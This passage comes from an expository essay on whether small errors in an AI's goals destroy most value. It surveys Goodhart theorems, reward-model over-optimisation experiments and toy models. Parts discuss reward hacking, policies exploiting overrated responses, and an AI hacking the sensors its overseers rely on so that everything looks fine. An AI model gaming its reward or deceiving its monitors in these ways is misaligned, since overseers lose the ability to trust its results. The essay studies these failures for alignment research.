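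The spike doesn't need to be very thin if the world can vary in many ways. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a ball of radius 0.1 fills about 2.6 ten-billionths of the volume. A billion tests placed uniformly at random in the cube would miss both the spike and the dip about 60% of the time.

Testing the worst outcome directly helps only a little. If there is a single worst outcome and the developers test only that one, V must roughly agree with U on it, which rules out total catastrophe. But Cross and colleagues note that V can still lead to outcomes arbitrarily close to the worst.

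Changing the optimiser helps much more. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1% of that ten-dimensional world has at most about a one in 39 million chance of landing in the spike, while a perfect maximiser is certain to land there. Both have the same goal, at the same distance from U. Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilisers for this reason, though a quantiliser also gives up the very best outcomes when its goal is right.

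### Learned rewards

Similar results hold for reward models, which are learned functions that score a language model's responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how to choose a good response to a prompt when the reward model is imperfect. They measure its error as ε², the average squared difference between its scores and the true reward over the responses the language model usually produces, so ε is a typical error.

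Whether a low average error is enough depends on coverage, which measures how well the language model's usual responses cover the good ones. For a comparison policy that always gives the same response, the coverage number is 1 divided by the probability that the language model produces that response, so a high number means poor coverage. If the best response appears once in 10,000 attempts, the number for a policy that always gives it is 10,000.

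Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret. Take any method of choosing responses, and any coverage number C from 16 up to the largest that the language model allows. There is then a true reward, a reward model with average squared error ε² and a comparison policy with a coverage number of at most C, such that the method falls short of the comparison policy by at least

¼ √(C × ε²).

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the typical error is 0.01. With C = 16 the guaranteed shortfall is 0.01, but with C = 10,000 it is 0.25. The shortfall grows with C because errors on rare responses hardly affect the average. A reward model can be wrong by a full point about a response that appears once in 10,000 attempts while adding only 0.0001 to its average squared error.

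Regret can therefore be high despite low average error when good responses are rare. Low average error does protect against high regret when they are common, because Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves the best regret possible in their framework.

A shortfall of 0.25 is far from losing almost everything, but a simple example shows how a small error can lead to that. Suppose a worthless response appears once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it above all the others but makes no other mistakes. The reward model's typical error is then at most 0.001. A common method, Best-of-N, generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so it picks the worthless response whenever that response is among the N. This happens about 0.1% of the time with N = 1,000 and 63% of the time with N = 1,000,000.

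Huang and colleagues prove that Best-of-N can get worse once N passes a threshold. Their algorithm uses the same reward model but avoids this by limiting how much it relies on high scores that may be wrong.

### A distance designed to track the loss

Some distances permit fatal small errors and others do not, so one could look for a distance that is small exactly when the possible loss is small. Skalse and colleagues construct a family of such distances, called STARC metrics, for agents that act over many steps. These metrics first remove every difference between two goals that doesn't affect how the goals rank policies (rules for choosing actions), then rescale both goals to a standard size and measure how far apart they are.

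They prove bounds in both directions. If V considers one policy at least as good as another, switching to it costs at most

K × R × d(U, V)

by the standard of U, where R is the difference in U between the best and worst policies and K is a constant. There are also always two policies for which the loss is at least a smaller constant times R × d(U, V). Any other distance with both properties is the same as a STARC metric up to constant factors.

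The proofs cover worlds with finitely many states and actions. In any such world, a small enough STARC distance rules out a catastrophic loss, so the existential reading is false for small enough e. But how small the distance must be depends on the world, and one that looks tiny may not be small enough when the agent has an enormous number of options. STARC metrics amount, up to constant factors, to the angle between two goals. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among a million options, half of them good and half worthless. V assigns the same values as U, except that it places one worthless option slightly above the good ones. The angle between the two goals is only about 0.1 degrees, yet an agent that optimises V picks the worthless option and loses everything. With a trillion options, the angle would be a thousand times smaller and the loss would be the same.

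These results also bear on the disagreement between Wentworth and Turner. Two goals that disagree only about events that cannot happen in a given world rank all policies there identically, so a distance that gives both an upper and a lower bound on the loss must treat them as the same goal. To do so, it must account for what the agent's actions can bring about. EPIC, an earlier distance, was meant to work without that information, and Skalse and colleagues prove that it gives neither bound. The distance must therefore depend on at least some of the dynamics. Both men could accept this, since Wentworth expected each scenario to have its own distance.

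### Reweighting and deletion

The original thought experiments describe goals by their components, which suggests measuring the distance between two goals by how much their weights on those components differ. Cross and colleagues consider agents that care about everything people care about but set their own trade-offs. Their result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible outcomes in which nothing people care about can improve without something else getting worse. Some agent of this kind drives human value down to η or below if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people.

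Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One point on the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction. Some goal that values both ranks that point highest, so the AI may sacrifice satisfaction completely even though it cares about it. Driving human value to its lowest possible level requires a frontier with a shape they call "not terribly natural".

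This result does not limit how wrong the trade-offs can be. An agent that valued a satisfied customer at a billionth of a meal would still qualify. A toy model shows how wrong they may have to be. The model and its figures are illustrative and do not come from the papers discussed here.

Suppose that human value has ten components and that an agent divides a budget of 1 among them. If xᵢ is the amount it spends on component i, then

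U = x₁^a₁ × x₂^a₂ × … × x₁₀^a₁₀,

where each weight aᵢ is 0.1. Because U is a product, spending nothing on any one component makes the whole outcome worthless. The near-miss goal V has the same form but uses weights b₁ to b₁₀, which also add up to 1.

At the best division of the budget by V, moving a little money from one component to another brings no gain. The logarithm of V rises at the rate bᵢ/xᵢ for each extra unit spent on component i, so this ratio must be the same for every component. Since both the weights and the amounts add up to 1, the agent spends exactly bᵢ on component i. An agent with human values would spend aᵢ. The share of the best attainable value that survives is therefore

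(b₁/a₁)^a₁ × (b₂/a₂)^a₂ × … × (b₁₀/a₁₀)^a₁₀.

The table shows what happens when one weight falls and the agent spreads the difference evenly over the other nine.

| Weight on one component | Share of value kept |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (correct) | 100% |
| 0.05 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 87% |
| 0.001 | 69% |
| 0.000001 | 35% |
| 0 (deleted) | 0% |

Halving one weight reduces the value by only 2%, and dividing it by 100 reduces the value by 31%. For an error in one weight to destroy 99% of the value, that weight would have to fall below about 4 × 10⁻²². Errors in several weights at once can do more damage, but not much if each error is moderate. If no weight is off by more than 0.05, the worst case has five weights at 0.05 and five at 0.15, and 87% of the value remains.

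Now let the distance between U and V be the largest error in any weight. The existential reading is false at a distance of 0.05, since no goal that close loses more than 13%. For the same human values, it is true at a distance of 0.1, which is just large enough to include deletions.

All ten deletions are fatal in this model, but they have probability zero under any smooth distribution over the weights, because each requires a weight of exactly zero. Near-deletions can also be fatal, and some smooth distributions make them fairly likely. For example, if one weight could have any order of magnitude between 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻¹ with equal probability, the chance of losing at least 99% of the value would be about 30%. The distribution may also not be smooth. If training sometimes produces a system that ignores a component completely, a weight of exactly zero has a nonzero probability, and only experiments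 can show how often that happens.

Losing a component may do little harm when a goal is a sum instead of a product. Suppose that the content-recommendation system of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had ten scores instead of four, with the same limit of 100 on the sum of their squares. The total is highest, at 31.6, when each score is about 3.16. An agent that ignores one score raises the other nine to 3.33 each, for a total of 30. It keeps 95% of the value, and even an agent that ignores nine of the ten keeps 32%.

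But even when value is a sum, neglecting one score can cancel out all the others if that score can fall far enough below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an agent settles on a final state, everything its goal omits ends up at the lowest possible level, because lowering it frees resources for the things the goal includes. In the example above, that level is zero. If the neglected score were community well-being and could fall to −30, it would cancel out everything gained on the other nine.

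The same mechanism explains their theorem that omitting even one thing people care about can leave them arbitrarily worse off. Roughly, the theorem requires that no feasible gain elsewhere can make up for an unlimited fall in any one of these things, and that the omitted thing can fall far enough. The product model fits this pattern because its logarithm is a sum of terms that fall without limit as spending approaches zero. The loss from an omission therefore depends on how far the omitted thing can fall and whether gains elsewhere can make up for it.

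### Existence and frequency

The theorems about catastrophic goals show that if all you know about a goal is that it agreed with human values on 99.9% of sampled outcomes, you have no guarantee that optimising it would avoid a catastrophe.

These results do not show how often a small error would destroy almost all value, because the proofs are built around the worst case. Cross and colleagues put the spike at the worst possible outcome. In the lower bound of Huang and colleagues, the rewards can depend on the method of choosing responses, so the researchers can pick rewards that make that method fail. Training processes are not designed to find the worst case. Suppose one process produces a catastrophic spike in half of its runs and another does so once in a trillion runs. The existence theorem holds for both, but only the first is obviously too dangerous to use.

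Cross and colleagues suggest that the missing distribution over goals should favour simple ones, since there is evidence that machine learning models tend to learn simple functions. But how simple a goal is depends on the language used to describe it, which here is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing a different machine can make the probability of a given goal as high or as low as one likes, so this approach also needs an assumption about which machine matches real training. Another approach treats the errors as random, and its conclusions depend heavily on how common extremely large errors are.

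## Mathematical results on the typical small error

An error in a goal could be random noise in the number the goal assigns to each option, a random change to a written specification, or the loss of one of the goal's many components. Each of these gives a probability distribution over errors, and under each distribution, the claim that almost all small errors destroy almost all value is true in some settings and false in others.

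### Random noise in the value of each option

Carlsmith calls the literature on extremal Goodhart the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. The argument is that once a powerful optimiser searches far beyond familiar options, a slightly wrong goal stops matching human values. Coming top by the wrong goal is then no evidence of an option's true value, so we should expect the option to be worth as much as one picked at random. A random arrangement of matter is worth roughly nothing to most people, so the future would be too. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, and says somebody needs to explain in much more detail when and why the match breaks down.

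A simple model shows when a typical small error destroys almost all value. The figures are illustrative calculations and do not come from a published paper. Suppose that an agent has N options, whose true values U are independent draws from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), so an average option is worth 0. The agent picks the option with the highest V, where V is U plus a random error. The errors are independent of one another and of U.

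If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of V is 1.01, of which U contributes 1. The best estimate of an option's true value is therefore V/1.01, however high V is. The highest V is on average √1.01 times the highest U, so the chosen option's expected true value is 1/√1.01, or 99.5%, of the best option's. This share does not depend on the number of options.

If each error is instead 0.1 times a Student t variable with 2 degrees of freedom, the distribution is still bell-shaped, but extreme values are much more common. The typical error hardly changes, with half the errors smaller than 0.08 in size, compared with 0.07 for the normal errors. But about one option in 200 now looks better than it is by more than 1. Normal errors would practically never be that large, even among a billion options.

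| Number of options | Average true value of the best | Share kept, normal errors | Share kept, Student t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 99.5% | about 90% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 99.5% | about 12% |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 99.5% | under 1% |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 99.5% | about 0.02% |

Among a billion options, the highest true value is about 6, while the largest error is usually above 2,000, so the error alone determines which option is chosen. Carlsmith's conclusion is correct in this case. With normal errors, the conclusion is false for every N, although the typical error is nearly the same size.

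The bottom row still does not establish that almost all small errors destroy almost all value, because values can vary widely around an average of zero. The agent has in effect picked an option at random, and a random option is worth more than 1% of the best one about 48% of the time. Only about 52% of the possible errors therefore lose more than 99% of the value. The result is different if valuable options are rare. Suppose that one option in a million is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. With the same Student t errors and a billion options, about a thousand options are valuable, but the agent picks a worthless one about 999,999 times in a million. The extra assumption that valuable options are rare comes from Carlsmith's remark about random arrangements of matter.

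### Theorems about tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the general result behind the table. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error is independent of U and suitably heavy-tailed, and the tail of U is sufficiently lighter, then the expected value of U among options with V at least t approaches its overall average as t grows. If the tail of the error is light enough instead, and U has no upper limit, this expected value grows without limit.

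"Catastrophic" here means that strong optimisation is no better than no optimisation. Whether that is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense depends on how good the average option is. If the agent chooses among plans that people have already vetted, an average one may be acceptable.

Kwa and colleagues also show that a common safeguard can fail. When engineers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to that behaviour, yet be no more useful than the original model. A policy can do this by very rarely producing a response that the reward enormously overrates. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and the scores of both appeared to be light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't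 prove them.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) considers true values that have an upper limit and errors that are independent of them. As the number of options grows, the expected true value of the chosen option rises to the limit if the errors are normal, falls back to the average if they have power-law tails, as in the Student t distribution, and levels off somewhere in between if they have exponential tails. That level could be 95% of the best value or 5%, depending on how large the errors are.

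The tail of the error distribution determines the expected value in the limit of many options, but getting close to that limit can take very many options. For Student t errors with ν degrees of freedom, Gui and colleagues find that the agent's expected advantage over an average option shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν), where N is the number of options. Reducing it by a factor of 100 takes 10,000 times as many options if ν is 2, but 10⁶⁰ times as many if ν is 30. In their simulations with up to 512 options, errors with 30 degrees of freedom did no visible harm, although in the limit they also bring the expected value down to the average.

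Small tests therefore reveal little about what a much stronger optimiser would do. For example, Best-of-N seldom picks the worthless one-in-a-million response when N is small. More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores changes the average result by at most Nδ times the range of true values.

The tail of U matters as well as the tail of the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that if both follow power laws and U has the heavier tail, V becomes an excellent guide to U among the top options. If the error has the heavier tail, V and U become negatively correlated there. Suppose that U in the example above is also a Student t variable with 2 degrees of freedom, ten times as spread out as the error. With a very large number of options, the winner then ranks first because of its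 true value, rather than its error, about 99 times in 100.

This is a problem for people who stress both that value is fragile and that the best futures would be astronomically better than ordinary good ones. If outstanding futures are common enough among the available options, they give U a heavy tail, which protects against random errors. That protection fails only if the errors have an even heavier tail, or if outstanding futures are so rare that overrated ones greatly outnumber them.

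### Strong, weak and benign effects

Researchers have named the possible outcomes of over-optimisation, but not consistently. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define them by what happens as an agent selects options with ever higher V:

| Effect | Correlation between U and V among the top options | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
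| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The strong effect guarantees that almost all value is lost, but only if the minimum is worthless or worse. The weak effect does not guarantee this, because it is compatible with keeping 98% of the value or none of it.

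The benign effect reveals a gap in the informal argument, because losing correlation does not always mean losing value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with normal errors, the correlation between U and V among the top options eventually falls to zero. But those options are all excellent, and V merely stops distinguishing between them. In the example above, the agent still keeps 99.5% of the best value.

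El-Mhamdi and Hoang earlier used "strong" for a negative correlation among the top options, a weaker condition than the one in the table. In one of their examples, U is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law. Stronger selection on V first raises the expected true value and then lowers it until it returns to the average of 0.5. They call this strong, but it is weak under the later definitions because the value never approaches its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "benign" for cases where U has a heavier tail than the error, so that optimisation stays useful. What a "strong Goodhart effect" implies about catastrophe therefore depends on which definition is in use.

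### Errors that are not independent

Most of these results assume that an option's error is independent of its true value, U. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors violate this assumption, and they give an example in which optimisation fails even though errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of U. In the example, U is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when U is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. An option that scores 10 is therefore far more likely to be mediocre with an error of 9 or more than to be worth 10. They say that the expected true value approaches 0 as optimisation increases, although the calculation appears to give 1, the top of the noisy range. Either way, optimising harder eventually stops raising the expected true value.

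Dependence can also make the agent's choice worse than a random pick. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal but their spread is greatest at one true value, the agent's choice converges on that value as N grows. If the worst options have the noisiest scores, it converges on the worst. In one simulation where this happened, the flawed score still ranked options correctly about 83% of the time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse options have heavier-tailed errors. The expected true value then falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of U.

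When errors depend on U, how fast value falls depends on more than how heavy the error's tail is. In an example that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, large errors go together with low true values, and the expected true value falls to its minimum of zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

Whether bad options have larger errors is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a pattern like this explains why other researchers have measured over-optimisation in reward models whose scores appear light-tailed. The responses with the highest errors might have features that people actively dislike.

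Dependence between the errors of different options can also reduce the loss. Suppose that the billion options in the Student t example fall into 100 groups of ten million, and that all the options in a group have the same error. The agent may choose the wrong group, but it picks the option with the highest true value in that group, because a shared error doesn't change the ranking within it. That option is worth 5.3 on average, which is 87% of the value of the best option overall. With independent errors of the same size, the agent kept 0.02%. A mistaken goal that misjudges whole categories of outcome by a constant amount is therefore much less dangerous than one with a separate error for every outcome, provided that each category contains something good.

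Marklund and colleagues rely on a similar assumption of independence in their theorem that virtually any fixed outcome-based objective leads a capable agent to catastrophe. They treat the true values of different outcomes as independent draws from the same distribution, so that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The objective must then contain at least

D / p

bits of information about what the designer wants if the average result is to be safe. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one given outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the result of optimising an arbitrary goal.

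For example, if the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields 0.001, and no single outcome has more than a one in a billion chance of being attainable, then D is about 4 bits and the objective needs at least four billion bits, or 500 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. In their example of an AI that maintains a company's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer would have to provide for millions or billions of outcomes because most would be unattainable.

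Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume that outcomes have unrelated values. For example, people who know that they would enjoy one holiday can usually guess that they would enjoy a similar one. They therefore extend the theorem to outcomes grouped into known categories, where outcomes in the same category have equal value and the values of different categories are independent. The bound then depends on how attainable a whole category is. They argue that a category may be no easier to attain than a single outcome, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a category are either all attainable together or all unattainable together. On that assumption, a world in which everyone is healthy is as hard to bring about as one exact history in which everyone is healthy. If a category is instead attainable whenever any of its outcomes is, far less information could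 be required.

### Random changes to a specification

The LessWrong remark that value falls off rapidly as someone mutates a 1,000-byte definition of happiness suggests a different distribution. Suppose that a share c of the bytes is critical, so that changing any one of them destroys almost all value, and that changing the others does little harm. If m changes fall on bytes chosen at random, the chance that they all miss the critical ones is

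(1 − c)^m.

If 30% of the bytes are critical and ten changes occur, the chance that none of them hits a critical byte is about 3%. The other 97% of the resulting goals lose almost everything, even though ten changes alter at most 1% of the definition, so it is very nearly true in this case that almost all small errors destroy almost all value. If only 1% of the bytes are critical, ten changes do no serious harm 90% of the time. All the figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured c, the fraction of bytes that are critical, for a definition of human values.

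If errors affect a fixed share of a definition, a longer definition will contain more of them. In a definition of a million bytes, a 1% error rate means 10,000 changes. Even if only one byte in a thousand is critical, the chance that all the changes miss the critical bytes is about one in 22,000. If human values are complex enough to need a long description, with critical information scattered throughout, then in this model even a low error rate is almost certain to damage something essential.

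Even for equally complex values, the result also depends on how the description stores the information. Suppose that 300 bytes are critical and each has a 1% chance of damage. All of them survive 5% of the time. If the description stores each critical byte three times and the reader uses the majority version, all the information survives 91% of the time.

Learned goals probably don't err like this, because a neural network learns from examples rather than copying a finished definition with occasional mistakes. Training also changes the network when it behaves badly, which removes some of the most harmful errors. If training caught nine out of ten critical changes in the ten-change example, the chance of avoiding serious harm would rise from 3% to 74%.

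But training can only correct errors that affect behaviour during training. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's argument that this makes goals different from beliefs. A false belief leads to failed predictions, so experience tends to correct it. Nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the designers' intentions on the training cases and diverges elsewhere. If most errors that survive training are of this kind, they may be more dangerous on average than random changes to the AI's values.

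Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, expects the first artificial minds to have no clearly separate goal. He pictures many interacting mechanisms whose final behaviour depends on how the mind resolves the tensions between them. On that view, reflection could turn a tiny initial difference into a large one, so the goal that the mind eventually optimised might no longer be close to the intended one.

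### The loss of one component among many

Yudkowsky's claim that more than one possible loss would be fatal does not say how likely any of them is. Suppose that human values have 20 components, all of them essential, and that training misses each with probability p. The chance of missing at least one depends on whether the losses occur together:

| Chance of missing each component | Independent losses | Losses in four groups of five | All lost together |
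|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 4% | 1% |
| 10% | 88% | 34% | 10% |

These calculations are also illustrative. In the middle case, training instills either all five components of a group or none of them, independently for each of the four groups.

If a goal has 20 essential components and training misses each one independently with probability p, the chance of a fatal loss reaches 99% only when p is about 21%. Training would then miss about four of the 20 on average, and a goal that lacks a fifth of what people care about is hardly a near miss. With 1,000 essential components, a 1% chance of missing each one makes a fatal loss more than 99.99% likely, even though the average goal still has 990 of them right. With only two essential components, the smallest number consistent with Yudkowsky's claim, the chance of a fatal loss is 2% when p is 1% and 19% when p is 10%.

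These chances of catastrophe are calculated over all training runs, including those that make no error, but the almost-all reading concerns only goals that contain an error. If all 20 components are essential, every error is fatal and the almost-all reading is true, even though 82% of training runs make no error when p is 1% and the losses are independent. If only three are essential, under the same assumptions, 18% of runs lose a component but only 3% lose an essential one, so about one flawed goal in six is fatal. To argue that catastrophe is likely, one must estimate how often training misses an essential component. The almost-all reading is true only if most components are essential or flawed goals lack several at once.

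Whether losses are independent depends on how a system acquires its values. If it learns about friendship, novelty and consciousness from separate evidence, it might miss one and not the others. If it learns a single general concept of what people want, it may get all 20 components or none. Catastrophe would then be much rarer for the same p, and fragility would be irrelevant, because a goal that lacks all 20 components is not close to human values.

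## Experiments on the errors that training produces

Calculation alone cannot show whether an AI system that learns its values would lose them one at a time, in groups or all at once, because that depends on training. Nobody can yet read a complete goal out of a trained network, so researchers study simpler things that networks learn, such as what a face looks like or which of two answers people prefer.

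An experiment can sample from a learned concept, for instance by having a network generate typical faces or classify ordinary photographs. It can also maximise the concept, by searching for whatever the network scores as most face-like. A powerful optimiser would maximise its goal, so good results from sampling may be a poor guide to what it would do.

### Generated faces

Image generators learn human faces from photographs, and Grace points out that they almost never leave out the nose. Faces are fragile by the reasoning of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, since a portrait missing only its nose does not look like a typical human face. Grace reproduces eight portraits, without cherry-picking, from This Person Does Not Exist, a website that displays computer-generated faces. She says that almost none of the faces on the site are blatantly misshapen, and that the worst she remembers was made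 of neon green goo. She finds it plausible that an AI system that learned her values as well as it learns faces would carry them out better than she does.

Eight good portraits are weak evidence by themselves. Even if 30% of portraits were bad, all eight would be good about 6% of the time. But Grace's impression is based on more than eight portraits, and the failure rate is presumably far below 30%. The comparison is good evidence that this kind of training rarely deletes a whole component, so a list of possible deletions is a poor guide to the errors that training produces.

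The face generator is much weaker evidence about optimisation, because it only samples. As with the worthless one-in-a-million response, a rare bad output that scores too highly does little harm until someone generates millions and keeps the top scorer. Jenner and Treutlein also object that a face generator imitates existing examples, whereas nobody has examples of superhuman performance to imitate. The obvious way to go beyond the examples would be to search for the image that a face detector rates highest, and they say that this image is not a face.

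### The most cat-like image

Anyone with access to an image classifier's internals can run such a search. They start with random pixels, calculate how slightly changing each pixel would alter the score for "cat", adjust all the pixels in the direction that raises the score, and repeat. Without further constraints, this tends to produce static and fine patterns that mean nothing to a person but get a high "cat" score from the classifier.

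A participant in the discussion of Grace's earlier essay proposed this search as a test of her optimism. If the image that a network rates most cat-like looked like a cat to people, then by analogy the utopia that a learned standard rates best would also be pretty good. The static suggests that networks fail this test.

That may be too harsh. The search covers every possible arrangement of pixels, almost all of which are static, and ordinary training never requires a classifier to tell a cat from static. When researchers confine the search to natural-looking images, the results are much more recognisable. The same learned concept can therefore pass or fail depending on which options the search covers, just as the railway agent's flawed goal did no harm once a lock prevented the crash. The laws of physics would limit a superintelligence's options too, but nobody knows whether they would rule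 out worthless outcomes that its learned values rate highly.

Brains might not pass the test either. Neuroscientists have run a similar search on face-selective neurons in monkeys and found synthetic images that excited those neurons about as strongly as faces do, but people did not see the images as faces. A person's concept of a face presumably involves far more than a few such neurons, so a fair comparison would have to find the images that a whole brain judges most face-like, and nobody knows how to do that.

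In a 2025 essay on how human-like an AI's motivations need to be, Carlsmith contrasts classifying unfamiliar pictures of cats with creating the most cat-like image possible. He suspects that classification can tolerate a less accurate concept of a cat because it does not push the concept to its extremes. He thinks image classifiers handle unfamiliar pictures reasonably well, though they remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network but not a person. He uses this contrast to argue for goals that tolerate error.

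He also asks how one should test for the most cat-like image. Asking an image generator for one produces a reasonable picture of a cat, but searching pixel by pixel can produce static. Carlsmith leans towards the search as the better test, because a system may not know what it would rate highest, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them. But he finds the question conceptually unclear. The request may show what the system understands about cats, while the search shows what one part of it would reward. An AI system that optimised its own goal might do something in between, depending on whether it used its general understanding to interpret the goal.

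### Whether machines and people find the same things similar

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew a more optimistic lesson from machine vision in an exchange with Wentworth. Wentworth had argued that nobody knows how to write down a measure of distance between outcomes that matches human concepts. Shah answered that machine learning seems very good at learning such measures. He argued that any simple hand-written rule for recognising objects would be fragile, yet trained networks recognise them well. He blamed adversarial examples on limited data. With richer data, including touch, sound and interaction with objects, he expected a network to form roughly the same concept of a tree as people have, though it might not know about Christmas trees.

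Wentworth replied that a network can predict images accurately without representing the same things as similar that people do. It might be excellent at filling in hidden pixels or predicting how objects will move, but still represent two very different situations as close together. He argued that safety depends on whether the network's measure of similarity agrees with the human one. If it doesn't, two outcomes that the AI represents as almost the same could be a good future and a disaster.

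Wentworth and Shah agreed that a vision model trained on richer data would have a concept of a tree that people would recognise as similar to their own. But Wentworth did not expect the same to hold for values unless researchers could verify the match. Shah said he was predicting what would happen, not claiming that anyone could verify it. Wentworth compared this to designing the world's largest bridge. An engineer might take comfort from the record of millions of smaller bridges, but would still want to run simulations before building.

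Shah's prediction is about the errors that training is likely to produce, which is what matters for the almost-all reading of fragility, whereas Wentworth wanted assurance against any fatal error, which is hard to get if the existential reading is true. Despite his optimism, Shah thought things would be reasonably likely to go badly if someone froze an AI's learned picture of human values and then greatly increased its abilities, although he expected a real system to keep learning. He did not claim to know what data would teach a system human values.

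Later evidence does not settle the dispute. Carlsmith notes that researchers who look inside AI systems often find representations that people can recognise, but he warns of serious selection effects, since recognisable representations are easier to notice and report. Bowers et al. argue that many claims about the correspondence between deep networks and human vision are unjustified, though they agree that such networks will be important in modelling it.

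Research on faces shows why the question is hard to answer with ordinary cases. Models of very different designs predict people's judgements of similarity about equally well on randomly chosen pairs of faces. The models must disagree somewhere, but random pairs seldom reveal where. All of these tests use samples of existing images instead of a search for the image on which a model and a person disagree most.

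### Reward models under increasing optimisation

The most detailed measurements of maximisation come from reward models. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton established the standard experiment in 2022. They used one reward model, the gold model, in place of human judgement and trained other models, the proxies, on its preferences. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score, which the experiment treats as true quality.

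*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the result by saying that true quality at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines. The KL divergence measures how far the optimised model's behaviour has moved from its starting point. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the decline occurs both when reinforcement learning changes the model itself and when Best-of-N only selects among its answers.

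For Best-of-N, Gao and his colleagues described the improvement over the original model with the formula

improvement = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of K, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The improvement peaks when d is α/(2β) and falls back to zero when d is twice as large. The table shows what the formula implies for a proxy whose peak comes at about 150 answers per question. That peak is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement.

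| Answers generated per question | Improvement in true quality, relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 10 | 83% |
| 150 | 100% |
| 8,192 | 83% |
| 1 million | 38% |
| 24 million | 0% |
| 1 billion | −49% |

With a few thousand answers, quality in this example is only somewhat below its peak. The rows from a million upwards apply the formula to far more answers than researchers usually generate, and it may not hold there. If it does, more optimisation eventually makes the answers worse than the original model's.

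When the improvement is zero, the answers are as good as they were before any optimisation, so a language model that already wrote sensible answers is still useful. The scores also can't show that 99% of all value has been lost, because preferences depend only on differences in quality. Adding 10 to the score of every answer would leave every preference the same but change the percentage lost. The experiments can therefore show that optimisation has cancelled its own benefits, but not that it has destroyed almost all value.

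Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each. The experiment maximises a learned concept, but only over answers that an ordinary language model had produced.

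They found that the highest true quality a proxy could deliver grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M, although a plain logarithm did almost as well. Progress on such a curve is slow. In the simplest case of their theory, where every comparison is relevant to every question, the upper limit on the improvement is

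σ × √(2 × log(1 + 2M)),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality among answers. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data buys 37% more improvement. Grace expects the distance between an AI's values and human values to shrink with more data. The direction of this result agrees with her, but it suggests that each further gain could require far more data than the last.

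How a proxy handles uncertainty partly determines whether quality falls after its peak or only stops rising. In the mathematical model that Aouad and colleagues use, one proxy rates each answer at its expected true quality, given the available comparisons. This proxy does not, on average, overrate the answers it ranks highest, so optimising it harder eventually stops improving quality but does not reduce it. Quality declines only if a proxy overrates those answers. Researchers have reduced the decline by scoring uncertain answers more cautiously or by combining several proxies.

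A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), says that a broad class of methods like Best-of-N inevitably improve results at first and then make them worse. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, choosing from more options did no harm, so the decline cannot be inevitable for every kind of error. The decline seen in experiments is therefore evidence that the errors of real proxies do not fit the simple model in that example.

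Random mistakes in the training data appear to matter less. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the relationship between data and peak quality stayed the same. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, unlike a mistake that affects every label in the same way.

Jenner and Treutlein worry most about mistakes of that kind. They describe an AI that hacks all the sensors people rely on, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. A reward model trained on human approval could be accurate in nearly every normal situation and still give the hacked case a high score, because the people who supplied the approval would have been fooled too. More data of the same sort would not help. Experiments with a gold model cannot detect this error, because they measure only how well a proxy copies the gold model, whose judgement they treat as correct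 by definition.

### Narrow training with broad effects

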